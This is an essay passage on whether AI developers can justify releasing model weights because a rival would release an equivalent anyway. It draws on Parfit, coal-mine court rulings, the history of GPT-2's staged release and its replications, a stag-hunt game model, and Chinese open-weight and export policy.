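Suppose that you can save either J's life or K's arm, and you know that someone else will save J if you don't. Derek Parfit says in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that you should save the arm, because only the arm depends on you. He measures harm the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. So far this favours the inevitability argument.

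Parfit describes two people, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him. If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither X nor Y harmed the man, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's solution is that an act can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To exclude bystanders, he counts only the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

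The two acts can also happen at different times. In another version, X tricks the man into drinking a slow poison, and Y kills him for reasons of his own before it takes effect. X and Y are again guilty together, since the man would have lived only if both had acted differently. In a third version, Y kills the poisoned man only because he is about to die anyway and killing him will save someone else's life. Parfit now blames X alone, because Y would have done nothing without the poison.

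These cases carry over fairly well to developers who publish. Suppose developer A releases a model in January and developer B, working independently, releases an equivalent one in July. A alone is responsible for the misuse before July. The misuse after July would have happened even if only one of them had published, so on Parfit's view they are responsible for it together. The previous section's estimate of expected harm counts only the first six months. That correctly measures the difference A made, but A also shares responsibility for the later misuse.

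If B published only because A had done so, A looks like the poisoner and bears the blame for the later harm too. Mostaque's boast about catalysing later image models then seems more like an admission of blame than a defence. A follower can have a stronger excuse. If EleutherAI was right that OpenAI's paper had already done nearly all the damage, and if EleutherAI's own models did some good, the group resembles Y in the third version, who made use of a harm that nobody could prevent by then.

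The inevitability argument, however, is usually about a rival who hasn't published yet, whereas in all three of Parfit's cases the second person acts. In a variant of the first case, Y stands beside X with a loaded gun, ready to shoot if X doesn't, and goes home when X fires. X's shot made no difference compared with what would have happened otherwise, and because Y never fired, there is no set of harmful acts that X's shot belongs to. Applied strictly, Parfit's principles imply that nobody wronged the dead man, which can't be right, because X murdered him.

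There are two possible repairs, and X remains guilty under both. The first is to count Y's preparations as part of the set. That could work for a rival with a finished model and an announced release date, since the rival has at least done something, but not for a lab that somebody merely predicts will train such a model one day. The second is to give up the idea that harm is always a matter of comparison, and to say that X killed the man because X's bullet did. Most people would say this, and it brings back Williams's distinction between what I do and what others would do.

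The second actor may also never act, in which case the harm would not have happened without the first release. Parfit warns against rounding small chances down to zero when the stakes are high. A nuclear engineer who ignored every one-in-a-million fault would cause a disaster, given enough components and days. Similarly, a developer who is 99% sure that someone else would release the model still has to count the 1% chance that no one would.

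### Coal mines in court

Mining companies have often made the same argument, which lawyers call market substitution. Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Market Substitution, Climate Change and Coal Royalty Revenue in Queensland and NSW*, sum it up as "if we don't mine it, someone else will". They report that Queensland's Land Court had until very recently repeatedly applied it in approving coal mines.

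The leading rejection of this argument came from the NSW Land and Environment Court in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine, whose coal would mostly go to steelmakers. Mining and burning that coal would have added at least 37.8 million tonnes of greenhouse gases over the mine's life. The company's economist said that if Australia didn't meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The chief judge, Brian Preston, refused to assume this, because whether another mine would replace Rocky Hill depends on demand, supply and price, and the company had offered no evidence that one would. He also found "no inevitability" that poorer countries would approve new mines, since they might follow Australia's lead instead.

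Preston relied partly on American rulings. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a federal agency's claim that refusing coal leases would change nothing because buyers would get the same amount elsewhere. The judges called this irrational, because it ignored supply and demand: when coal is scarcer it costs more, and people burn less of it. In another American case that year, an agency had counted the economic benefits of expanding a mine while treating the emissions as zero, on the grounds that other coal would be burned instead. The court found that arbitrary. (The agency had made the mistake of discounting the harms and not the benefits.)

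Preston also saw a logical flaw in the defence. If a mine's effects are unacceptable, he wrote, they don't become acceptable because some other mine might have the same effects. This sounds like a moral principle that would hold even if substitution were certain, but he kept describing the other mine as hypothetical and uncertain, so it isn't clear how he would have ruled if substitution had been proven.

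Preston concluded that nobody needed Rocky Hill because existing and approved Australian mines could supply the same kind of coal. That also weakens his reasoning, since it is evidence that steelmakers would have burned much of the same coal anyway. The ruling didn't depend on this point, because he said he would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social effects alone. New South Wales planners still adopted his approach to climate change. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case*, they rejected the large Bylong mine on similar reasoning that September.

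The best-known ruling the other way is an earlier one from Queensland, whose highest court let the Alpha mine go ahead, according to The Guardian's *Climate change challenge to Gina Rinehart’s Alpha mine dismissed by court* (2016). A lower court had found that the mine wouldn't raise global emissions, because Asian power stations would buy their coal elsewhere. But the appeal judges also said that miners could be found in breach of the state's environmental law if someone showed that burning their exports added to emissions. So courts in both states treated substitution as a question of fact, and they reached different answers about different mines.

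Some of this doesn't apply to AI. Coal is finite and its price rises when a mine closes, so another mine rarely replaces all of the lost supply. Anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, so a single equivalent model could replace the withheld one for everyone who can run it. A court that followed Preston would have reason to focus less on how much of the gap a rival would fill and more on whether and when the rival would publish.

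### A developer who is sure of being replaced

On Glover's view, the developer with a week's lead may publish if the good done in that week outweighs the harm, counting side effects such as the chance that a public refusal would make other labs hesitate and the chance that publishing would give them an excuse to do the same. MacAskill would ask for a wider margin, because the decision leaves the people harmed during that week worse off. What happens when many developers reason this way is a separate problem.

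What the developer believes would matter to Williams. If it thinks that nobody should publish such a model, it has a strong reason to refuse, unless releasing its own version would prevent something far worse, as Jim's shot would. If it thinks the model is harmless, its integrity isn't at stake.

On Parfit's view, a developer that publishes a week before its rival shares responsibility for the misuse that follows, and the presence of a second developer doesn't halve its blame. If it withholds the weights and the rival goes ahead, the victims are hardly better off, but the developer has no part in the harm. Preston would first require the developer to prove its claim about the rival with evidence, not just certainty, that the rival has an equivalent model and intends to publish it.

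## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) admitted that the company did this without knowing whether other labs would publish something similar, or how quickly. Other developers then had to decide whether to wait. Most of the evidence about their reasons comes from Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with many of the people involved.

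GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, one word at a time. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages, and at its best it could stay coherent for a page or more. One sample was a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes that included a plausible biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI's staff worried about fake news articles, impersonation and spam. So on 14 February the company published a paper and a model about a twelfth the size of the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It withheld the training code, the data and the weights of the larger versions.

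In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. OpenAI claimed only that holding the model back would limit who might do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

Competition was one reason OpenAI announced GPT-2 when it did. In January, Google researchers had written about a related model and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, expected Google to release its work in the normal way and wanted OpenAI to frame the subject first. He also called the decision to hold back GPT-2 partly symbolic. AI labs rarely held models back, and OpenAI wanted to start the practice before it was badly needed.

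### What the critics predicted

An assistant professor at New York University told journalists that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two". The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated the cost in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics chips for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would take 80 chips for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that allowing for trial and error. A group willing to take ten months could buy eight chips and do it for about $20,000.

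Howard expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the extra time. But he worried that a foreign government that wanted to flood an election with disinformation could easily pay the $100,000 price, while many of the small organisations that might help defend against it could not. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Leahy's copy

The first comparable model, Grover, came in late May from researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who had built it in about two months. They trained it to write fake news so that they could train a detector. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, thought the biggest danger was that researchers couldn't study such models and prepare defences. His team published its training code but held back the largest version, because he didn't want to "rub people the wrong way". He sent that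 version to researchers who emailed him, after quickly looking up their names.

In early June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2. He promised in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* to release his copy on 1 July unless someone showed him a convincing reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and had never worked with this type of model before. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's published code was about 80% of what he needed.

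Leahy gave his reasons in an essay, "GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker". He argued that the technology might push people to get better at dealing with misinformation online. He didn't want to rely on automatic detectors, because people would then be trusting a machine's judgement instead of their own. In his interview he admitted that he was also motivated by less lofty things. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed, and the air of danger around GPT-2 made copying it "much cooler".

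Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published the essay, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the company's head of policy, and some of GPT-2's builders. Clark gave him more detail about possible misuse, citing Russia's social media campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy took this seriously but still meant to release his model. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm. He argued that the field needed a habit of caution before anyone built something far more powerful, and that OpenAI's delay was an early attempt to create that habit.

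That changed Leahy's mind. He didn't want to be the "famous case" of the first person to break the norm, and within a week of the essay he announced that he would keep the model to himself.

Shlegeris had identified a harm that people who make the inevitability argument tend to overlook. Even if someone else was bound to release a copy, Leahy would have been the person who showed that a lab's request for time could be ignored. Glover made a similar point about weapons scientists, whose refusal can affect their colleagues even when the weapons get built anyway. A defender of release could answer that someone else would have broken the norm anyway, as someone did in August. But by then several companies had publicly agreed to wait, which they might not have done if a student had already made waiting look pointless.

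Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. His *Addendum* compares the two models by perplexity, a score that is lower when a model predicts text better. On the LAMBADA test, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy scored 109.47. Leahy blamed his own rookie mistakes for the mix-up and doubted that the copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. So he gave up less by holding it back than it had seemed. He thought the faults were easy to fix, though, and Zellers guessed that another month and more money would have produced something much better. If they were right, Leahy gave up the chance to publish a working copy in July, perhaps a month before anyone else did.

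### The first equivalent model

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their replication of GPT-2 on 22 August. *OpenGPT-2* reports scores similar to the original's on most tests. Shevlane puts the replication slightly behind the full GPT-2 and ahead of the next size down, a 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had released on 20 August.

The students argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy. They had copied it with no experience in language modelling, so "an overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. They also thought large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, and wanted other researchers to have one to build on. They had hoped to study GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI hadn't given them access.

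The work was easy enough that many people could have published a copy, but that doesn't show that any of them would have done so soon. OpenAI had just reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. The students had better evidence that the model would soon be public, because OpenAI said in the same announcement that it planned to release the full model in a few months. It did so on 5 November, so the students' release brought public access forward by eleven weeks at most. This makes theirs one of the stronger uses of the inevitability argument.

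It is less clear how easy the copying was. Gokaslan and colleagues based their code on Grover's, which hadn't existed in February. They estimated that the cloud computing needed to train the model once would cost about $50,000. Their post had originally given $500,000, the value of all the free computing that the project used, and one reader asked whether the post's "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. The students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. They had trained ten models with different settings, and the first was the best. Gokaslan later said that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000.

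The lower figures are only enough if the first attempt works. Leahy's didn't, although he estimated that he used about $43,000 worth of computing power. A group that had never done this before would need to budget for several attempts, so a realistic total is probably between $50,000 and $500,000.

### Google's free computers

Google supplied the machines for both student projects through a programme called TensorFlow Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of its AI chips. Leahy had "basically given up" after finding that the chips he was using had too little memory. The programme's staff then happened to write to him for feedback, and when he told them what he was trying to build, they offered him a much larger cluster. Gokaslan and Cohen had no success with the application form, so they found someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme. Google's team was happy to help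 but asked them to release the model quietly, because it didn't want press stories about the company giving out "dangerous compute".

According to Gokaslan, Google was advertising its chips. For a while it was much easier to train a model like GPT-2 on them than on its rival NVIDIA's, and every paper that used them showed this. Researchers who built on the code would then tend to stay with Google, because switching to another kind of chip meant rewriting it. The Grover and Salesforce teams also thanked Google for help with computing.

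A small team at one company could therefore have slowed both students down by saying no, though it probably couldn't have stopped them for good. Gokaslan said a friend's start-up had spare Google credits, and NVIDIA soon published code for training such models on its own chips. But the inevitability argument is about months of delay, and in this case some of those months depended on a marketing decision.

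### Salesforce, and the full release

In September Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that was easier to steer than GPT-2. A user could ask for text in the style of a product review, a news site or a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Some researchers had said after February that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be much use to a propagandist, so CTRL removed one reason not to worry about models of this size.

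*CTRL* (2019) justifies the release mainly by appeal to scientific openness. It adds that voluntary moratoriums have historically been an inadequate way for scientists to govern technologies with both good and bad uses. Shevlane calls this reasoning arguably circular, because the people claiming that researchers can't restrain themselves were researchers deciding whether to hold back a model. Salesforce also stressed that it had sought a review from experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations. A Partnership employee said that its members took no part and that its staff never recommended a release.

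The Grover team also published its largest model that month, on the grounds that similar ones were already public. By then it was fairly safe to claim that another release would pose little marginal risk.

OpenAI had used similar reasoning. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because it believed many others could already train an equally good one. It listed the likelihood and timing of replication among the factors it had considered. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August. It said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete test of staged release, in which a developer publishes smaller versions first and the full weights later. Cameron admitted in his interview that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

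### The groups that waited

Hugging Face, which made a chatbot at the time, trained its own GPT-2 shortly after the announcement. It was publicly committed to open source, but it wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff said that going first would have been unfair, given how much the company had borrowed from GPT-2, and that Hugging Face had assumed OpenAI would release the model soon anyway. The inevitability argument uses the same assumption to defend releasing a model, but it also supports waiting, because a delay does little harm if the public is about to get the model regardless.

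AI21, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its text generator, although it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news and wasn't sure anyone could suppress the technology. It followed OpenAI's lead out of "much respect for our colleagues", which suggests that a norm can influence people who don't share the fear behind it.

NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of GPT-2, and did not release the weights. According to Cameron, the company wanted to avoid bad publicity. He worked for OpenAI and may have been guessing, but the explanation is plausible. But NVIDIA published the training code, which helped to sell its chips, and Gokaslan thought that a high-school student with enough money could use the code to build a model.

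The evidence is most limited for the team from Facebook and Harvard. For *Real or Fake?*, Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues (2019) trained a model of roughly GPT-2's size to produce text for testing detectors, but they didn't publish the model. Shevlane counts it among several that Facebook, Google and Microsoft quietly withheld because of the risks, but he couldn't get interviews with the people who built them.

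Some companies continued to hold models back after anyone could download GPT-2. In January 2020, Google announced a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters but did not release the weights, citing concerns about safety and bias. Shevlane thinks companies find this easier than universities do. Their managers can block a publication, and they employ lawyers and press officers who worry about how a release will look. Nobody at Brown had similar control over the two master's students.

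### Who was right?

The critics were right that someone else would release a substitute, but it took three times as long as the professor's upper estimate. OpenGPT-2 appeared six months and eight days after OpenAI's announcement. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor had to wait 4 to 7 months to download a comparable model, and he counts the delay as a partial success.

The critics were less right about the reason, because they treated the number of people who could copy GPT-2 as a guide to when a copy would appear. Most of the groups that had a copy by August had not released it. The date depended on who was willing to publish, and one of the people most likely to do so had changed his mind after two conversations. A developer that wants to predict the release of a substitute therefore needs to know what its rivals intend as well as what they can build. Solaiman and colleagues wrote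 that in 2019 OpenAI was largely unable to learn the status of other groups' replications, partly because researchers keep unpublished work private. They recommended better communication between labs, since the effect of one lab's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide.

The delay probably didn't prevent much harm. OpenAI monitored online forums where people had organised disinformation and abuse, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building tools to do it. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that staged release mainly affects people with low or middling skills and resources. Governments and sophisticated criminal groups were more likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model, and OpenAI couldn't easily observe them. As Howard had pointed out, they could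 also afford to make their own copy.

The last few months of the delay gave especially little protection, because anyone who wanted to write convincing fake news could already do nearly as well with the version that OpenAI had released in August. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave that version's writing a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, against 6.91 for the full model's.

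The delay did produce some research. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but thought it was too inaccurate to use alone. Only four outside institutions became research partners, though, and Cameron recalled a colleague warning him in April that OpenAI was nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Giving more researchers access might have made the delay more useful. It might also have lengthened the delay, since the Grover team and the Brown students both built their own models partly because they couldn't get proper access to OpenAI's.

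### Which fears came true

Jack Clark, who had by then left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the episode in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). He wrote that every misuse OpenAI listed did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and that the effects had been less serious than he expected. He thought the most disruptive use so far was people churning out low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't predicted. He and his colleagues had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do, but in practice misuse spread once anyone could use the technology through a simple website.

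If that is right, releasing GPT-2 in February 2019 would have done little harm even if nobody had ever copied it. The critics' conclusion holds up, but mainly because the model was weak rather than because someone else would have released one anyway. OpenAI couldn't have been sure beforehand that the model was too weak to do much harm. Clark now thinks OpenAI should have run more experiments to back up its warnings.

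He also suspects that withholding the model backfired. If OpenAI had simply released it, he writes, fewer people would have made their own, because fewer would have wanted to "prove us wrong". Leahy's account of his motives supports this, and so does the title of the Brown students' post, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too". But besides withholding the model, OpenAI announced that it was remarkable, called it too risky to publish and released a paper on how to build it. A lab that kept quiet might have had longer before anyone copied its work, but it would not have started the public discussion that OpenAI wanted.

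Clark's last argument is that GPT-2 quickly became much cheaper to train. He takes an estimate that training cost $50,000 in 2019 and doubles it to be safe. He puts the 2024 cost at $250, or $500 with the same doubling, a 200-fold fall in five years. He concludes that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. The falling price is a good reason to expect that anything like GPT-2 will become public eventually. It is a much weaker reason to expect that within the first six months, when the price had barely moved and the students still needed Google to pay.

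## Does the argument make itself true when every developer accepts it?

Several groups built copies of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept them private, partly because OpenAI was still holding back its own. If each group had been sure that another was about to publish, it would have had less reason to wait, and one of them might well have released its copy first. Believing that a release is inevitable can therefore help cause it. A simple game can show how this depends on what the developers stand to gain and lose.

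### The release game

Ten developers each have a model that could do serious harm. Each decides whether to publish the weights without knowing what the other nine will do. A developer that publishes gains b, which might be customers, fame or the satisfaction of helping researchers. If anyone publishes, the harm happens, and further releases don't add to it, because criminals who have one such model gain nothing from a second. Each developer counts that harm as a loss of h, which is larger than b.

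Let b be 2 and h be 10. Any one developer then faces these results:

| | All nine others hold | At least one other publishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold | 0 | −10 |
| Publish | 2 − 10 = −8 | 2 − 10 = −8 |

Call the chance that at least one other developer publishes P. Holding is then worth −10 × P on average, while publishing is worth −8 whatever happens. In general, publishing is better when

b − h > −P × h

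which rearranges to

P > 1 − b/h

Here b/h is 0.2, so publishing pays once P is above 80%.

A developer can be 80% sure without strong evidence that any particular rival will publish, because P is the chance that at least one of nine rivals does. If each rival publishes with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that none does is (1 − q)⁹, which falls to 20% when q is only 16.4%. So a developer could think the odds were five to one against any particular rival publishing, and still conclude that it should publish.

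The more rivals there are, the less suspicion it takes:

| Number of other developers | Chance of release from each that makes publishing pay |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 33.1% |
| 9 | 16.4% |
| 19 | 8.1% |
| 49 | 3.2% |

P has to be higher for a more dangerous model, though by less than one might hope. If the harm is ten times as bad, so that h is 100 and b is still 2, P has to exceed 98%. With nine rivals, each would need a 35.3% chance of releasing its model.

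These figures depend on the developers deciding independently. Real labs read the same news and watch each other, so they tend to hold back or publish together. If the nine others always made the same decision, q would have to be 80%, the same as with a single rival.

### Two stable outcomes

If all ten developers hold back, each gets 0, and one that published alone would get −8. If all ten publish, each gets −8, and one that held back alone would get −10, because the harm would happen anyway and it would give up its gain. Both outcomes are stable because no developer can do better by changing course alone, but all ten prefer the one where everyone holds back.

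Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If a hunter doubts that the others will stay, he will leave to chase a hare, even though he would rather have a share of the stag.

The developers' beliefs determine the outcome. If each thinks that every rival has a 17% chance of publishing, then P, the chance that at least one of the nine rivals publishes, is 81.3% and all ten developers publish, but if each estimates 16%, P is 79.2% and all ten hold. Both forecasts were poor, because every rival publishes in the first case and none does in the second. But the developers in the first case will see nine rival releases and feel that they were right to think release was inevitable.

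A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence for the argument. The rivals may have published because they were making the same prediction.

### When the belief is not the cause

A developer can also be better off publishing no matter what its rivals do, and then pessimism about them doesn't affect the result. This can happen in two ways, which call for different remedies.

The developer may barely feel the harm. The 10 in the example is how much the developer cares about the harm, which could be far less than the damage to everybody else. A company that loses only 1 through lawsuits, bad publicity and guilt, and gains 2, will publish even if it is sure that nobody else would. Ten such companies would be content with the outcome, and only the public would lose. The companies have no reason to agree to hold back, so changing their behaviour would take a law or liability for the damage.

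The other is that being the only one to publish is especially valuable. Suppose a lone publisher gains 12 instead of 2, because it has the market to itself. If the others hold, it now gets 12 − 10 = +2 from publishing and 0 from holding. If someone else publishes, it still gets −8 from publishing and −10 from holding. Each developer does better by publishing in either case, yet when all ten publish, each gets −8 rather than 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The developers would all gain from a binding agreement to hold. Trusting each other's intentions isn't enough, because each would still gain by publishing if it expected the others to hold.

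Events in June 2026 suggest that one side's restraint can increase the other side's gain. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any company could download it and run it anywhere. Lawfare calls the timing no coincidence, though Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight and probably meant to publish it anyway. But the sales pitch surely worked better on customers who had just lost access to an American model.

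The last possibility is that one developer will publish no matter what. P is then 100%, and the prediction is true whether or not anyone believes it. The other nine each lose 2 by holding and prevent only whatever harm would have happened in the months before the committed developer published. They can use the inevitability argument in good conscience, but the committed developer can't, because its own decision makes the release inevitable.

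The difference between these cases is how rivals would react if they learned that one developer had definitely decided to hold its model back. Rivals who were releasing because they believed others would release anyway would become more willing to hold back too. If they benefit from releasing whatever others do, the news would leave their plans unchanged or make them keener to release.

### Will Chinese developers keep publishing?

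American commentators who say that someone else will publish usually mean a Chinese company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI all publish their best models, so which version of the game describes the present depends largely on what these companies do.

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many newspapers and commentators took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees. His *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that this was the first of four "views" in the speech, and that the second called for "security and controllability". The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.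 The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that official media also apply the phrase to chip designs, data sets and research. Xi could therefore honour it while keeping the most powerful weights in China.

Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They had good reasons to allow the releases. Open models bring prestige and get Chinese technology into products around the world. They help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut the expensive American labs. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives a similar list. None of these reasons depends on believing that someone else would release the models anyway.

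The companies have their own motives too. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said its leaders had realised that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still make some money. He also said that Americans wouldn't trust a Chinese company's online service, so publishing the weights was the only way into their market. Cheung and Wang (2026) report these remarks in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, along with an interview with a senior Zhipu engineer who argued that publishing changes little. The engineer said that most people lack the computers to run such large models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has them, already has better models.

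The engineer seems to put h very low, and Li seems to put b fairly high. Z.ai's change of mind shows one company's release leading to another's, as in the stag hunt. But Z.ai changed its mind because DeepSeek had shown that openness was good for business, and a promise of restraint from OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't have changed that.

Other Chinese companies are less committed to openness. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own online service, for what Webster thinks were business reasons, and also kept Qwen 3.7 closed. Two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba promised that Qwen 3.8 would be open. Moonshot's technicians told The Strategist's contributor in May that their research team favoured openness, while their marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

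Still, the prediction comes true if even one company publishes. If each of three committed companies had a 30% chance of giving up on open releases and they decided independently, the chance that all three would give up would be under 3%. But their decisions aren't independent, because a single order from Beijing could stop all of them at once. The chance that a Chinese lab publishes a dangerous model therefore depends less on the number of labs than on how much risk the Chinese government will tolerate.

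The Chinese government has considered such an order. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options included barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the idea mirrors the American restrictions of June, which Washington had lifted by then. If so, Chinese policy partly follows American policy, and American restraint might make Chinese restraint more likely even though it also makes Chinese releases more profitable.

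### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies had to register certain transfers from that day, before the rules were final, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A large model falls under the restrictions if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data", whatever their size.

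But the rules favour open technology. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source technology gets an automatic licence, which a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster described as "immediate reporting and export" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). 荣 (2026) gives examples in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese current affairs magazine. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions are exempt. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but is not exempt, because it is closed. So a company with a very large model could avoid some paperwork by publishing it.

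Within a week, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open releases and foreign licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some models it hasn't released yet, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). That is decent evidence that officials expect more open releases soon.

The draft still gives Beijing a point at which it could refuse a release, and Chinese legal scholars have already suggested where to draw the line. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a simple filing process for basic open models, security reviews for frontier ones, and a presumption against publishing core technology that bears on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, wants to bar the release of any weights that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Cheung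 and Wang note that these were still proposals in August. But if Beijing adopted Huang's rule, Chinese labs could no longer publish the models for which the argument that "someone else will publish it" would matter most.

Webster considers what might push officials that far. He doubts that they fear dissidents, since China already monitors its own internet closely. A cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model could do it, as could proof that a model had helped design a pathogen, though officials might instead require safeguards and leave the weights open. He also thinks officials are more relaxed because China is behind the United States. If American labs are about six months ahead, they should run into any new danger first, which would give Beijing time to block its own companies' next releases.

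He ends by warning against expecting a ban. American scholars spent decades asking when a richer China would become democratic, and he suspects that waiting for Beijing to close its models may be a similar mistake.

The prediction that someone else would release a similar model is true for a model about as capable as Kimi K3, because Moonshot has published Kimi K3. It is probably also true for a somewhat better model, mainly because publishing is good business for companies like Z.ai whatever the Americans do. But Beijing hasn't shown that it would let anyone publish a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and a Western developer that claimed Beijing would allow this would be guessing. If other labs believed that guess, or if it led Beijing to believe that the Americans were about to publish, it could help bring about the release it predicted.

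### Talking about a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of a similar loop between countries. They argued that describing AI development as a race could do damage even if nobody was racing. It could make governments feel insecure, discourage them from talking to each other and tempt developers to cut corners on safety, and so start a real race. They wanted researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

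Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was rushing to build superintelligence, and that American companies and politicians were using the idea that it was doing so to justify their own haste.

Some figures from Cheung and Wang fit his view. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies together spent $350 billion or more on AI, while their Chinese equivalents together spent less than $40 billion. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. But low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition, since American export controls have made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips.

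People who believe in the race reply that acting as though there were no rival would be reckless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that China would mount an enormous effort once its leaders understood the stakes. In his view, American labs can be cautious only if they have a comfortable lead, because a lab with a competitor right behind it can't stop to fix safety problems. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be partly right. Chinese companies clearly compete hard for customers, and Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known leaderboard for web design code within a day of being announced. But this commercial competition doesn't show whether the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

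Another reply is that better rhetoric wouldn't help much if developers release models because of their incentives. In the game, a change of belief helps the developers only if they are in a stag hunt. Z.ai would still want American customers even if every politician stopped using the word "race".

Talk of an AI race also doesn't always favour open releases. A government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to keep its best models to itself. In July, Reuters described China's leaders as starting to treat advanced AI as a national asset in need of controls. Zuckerberg and Hedlin use the rivalry with China to argue for publishing American models, but the same rivalry could lead China to stop publishing its own. If it did, there might be fewer of the open substitutes that the inevitability argument relies on.

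### Conditional promises

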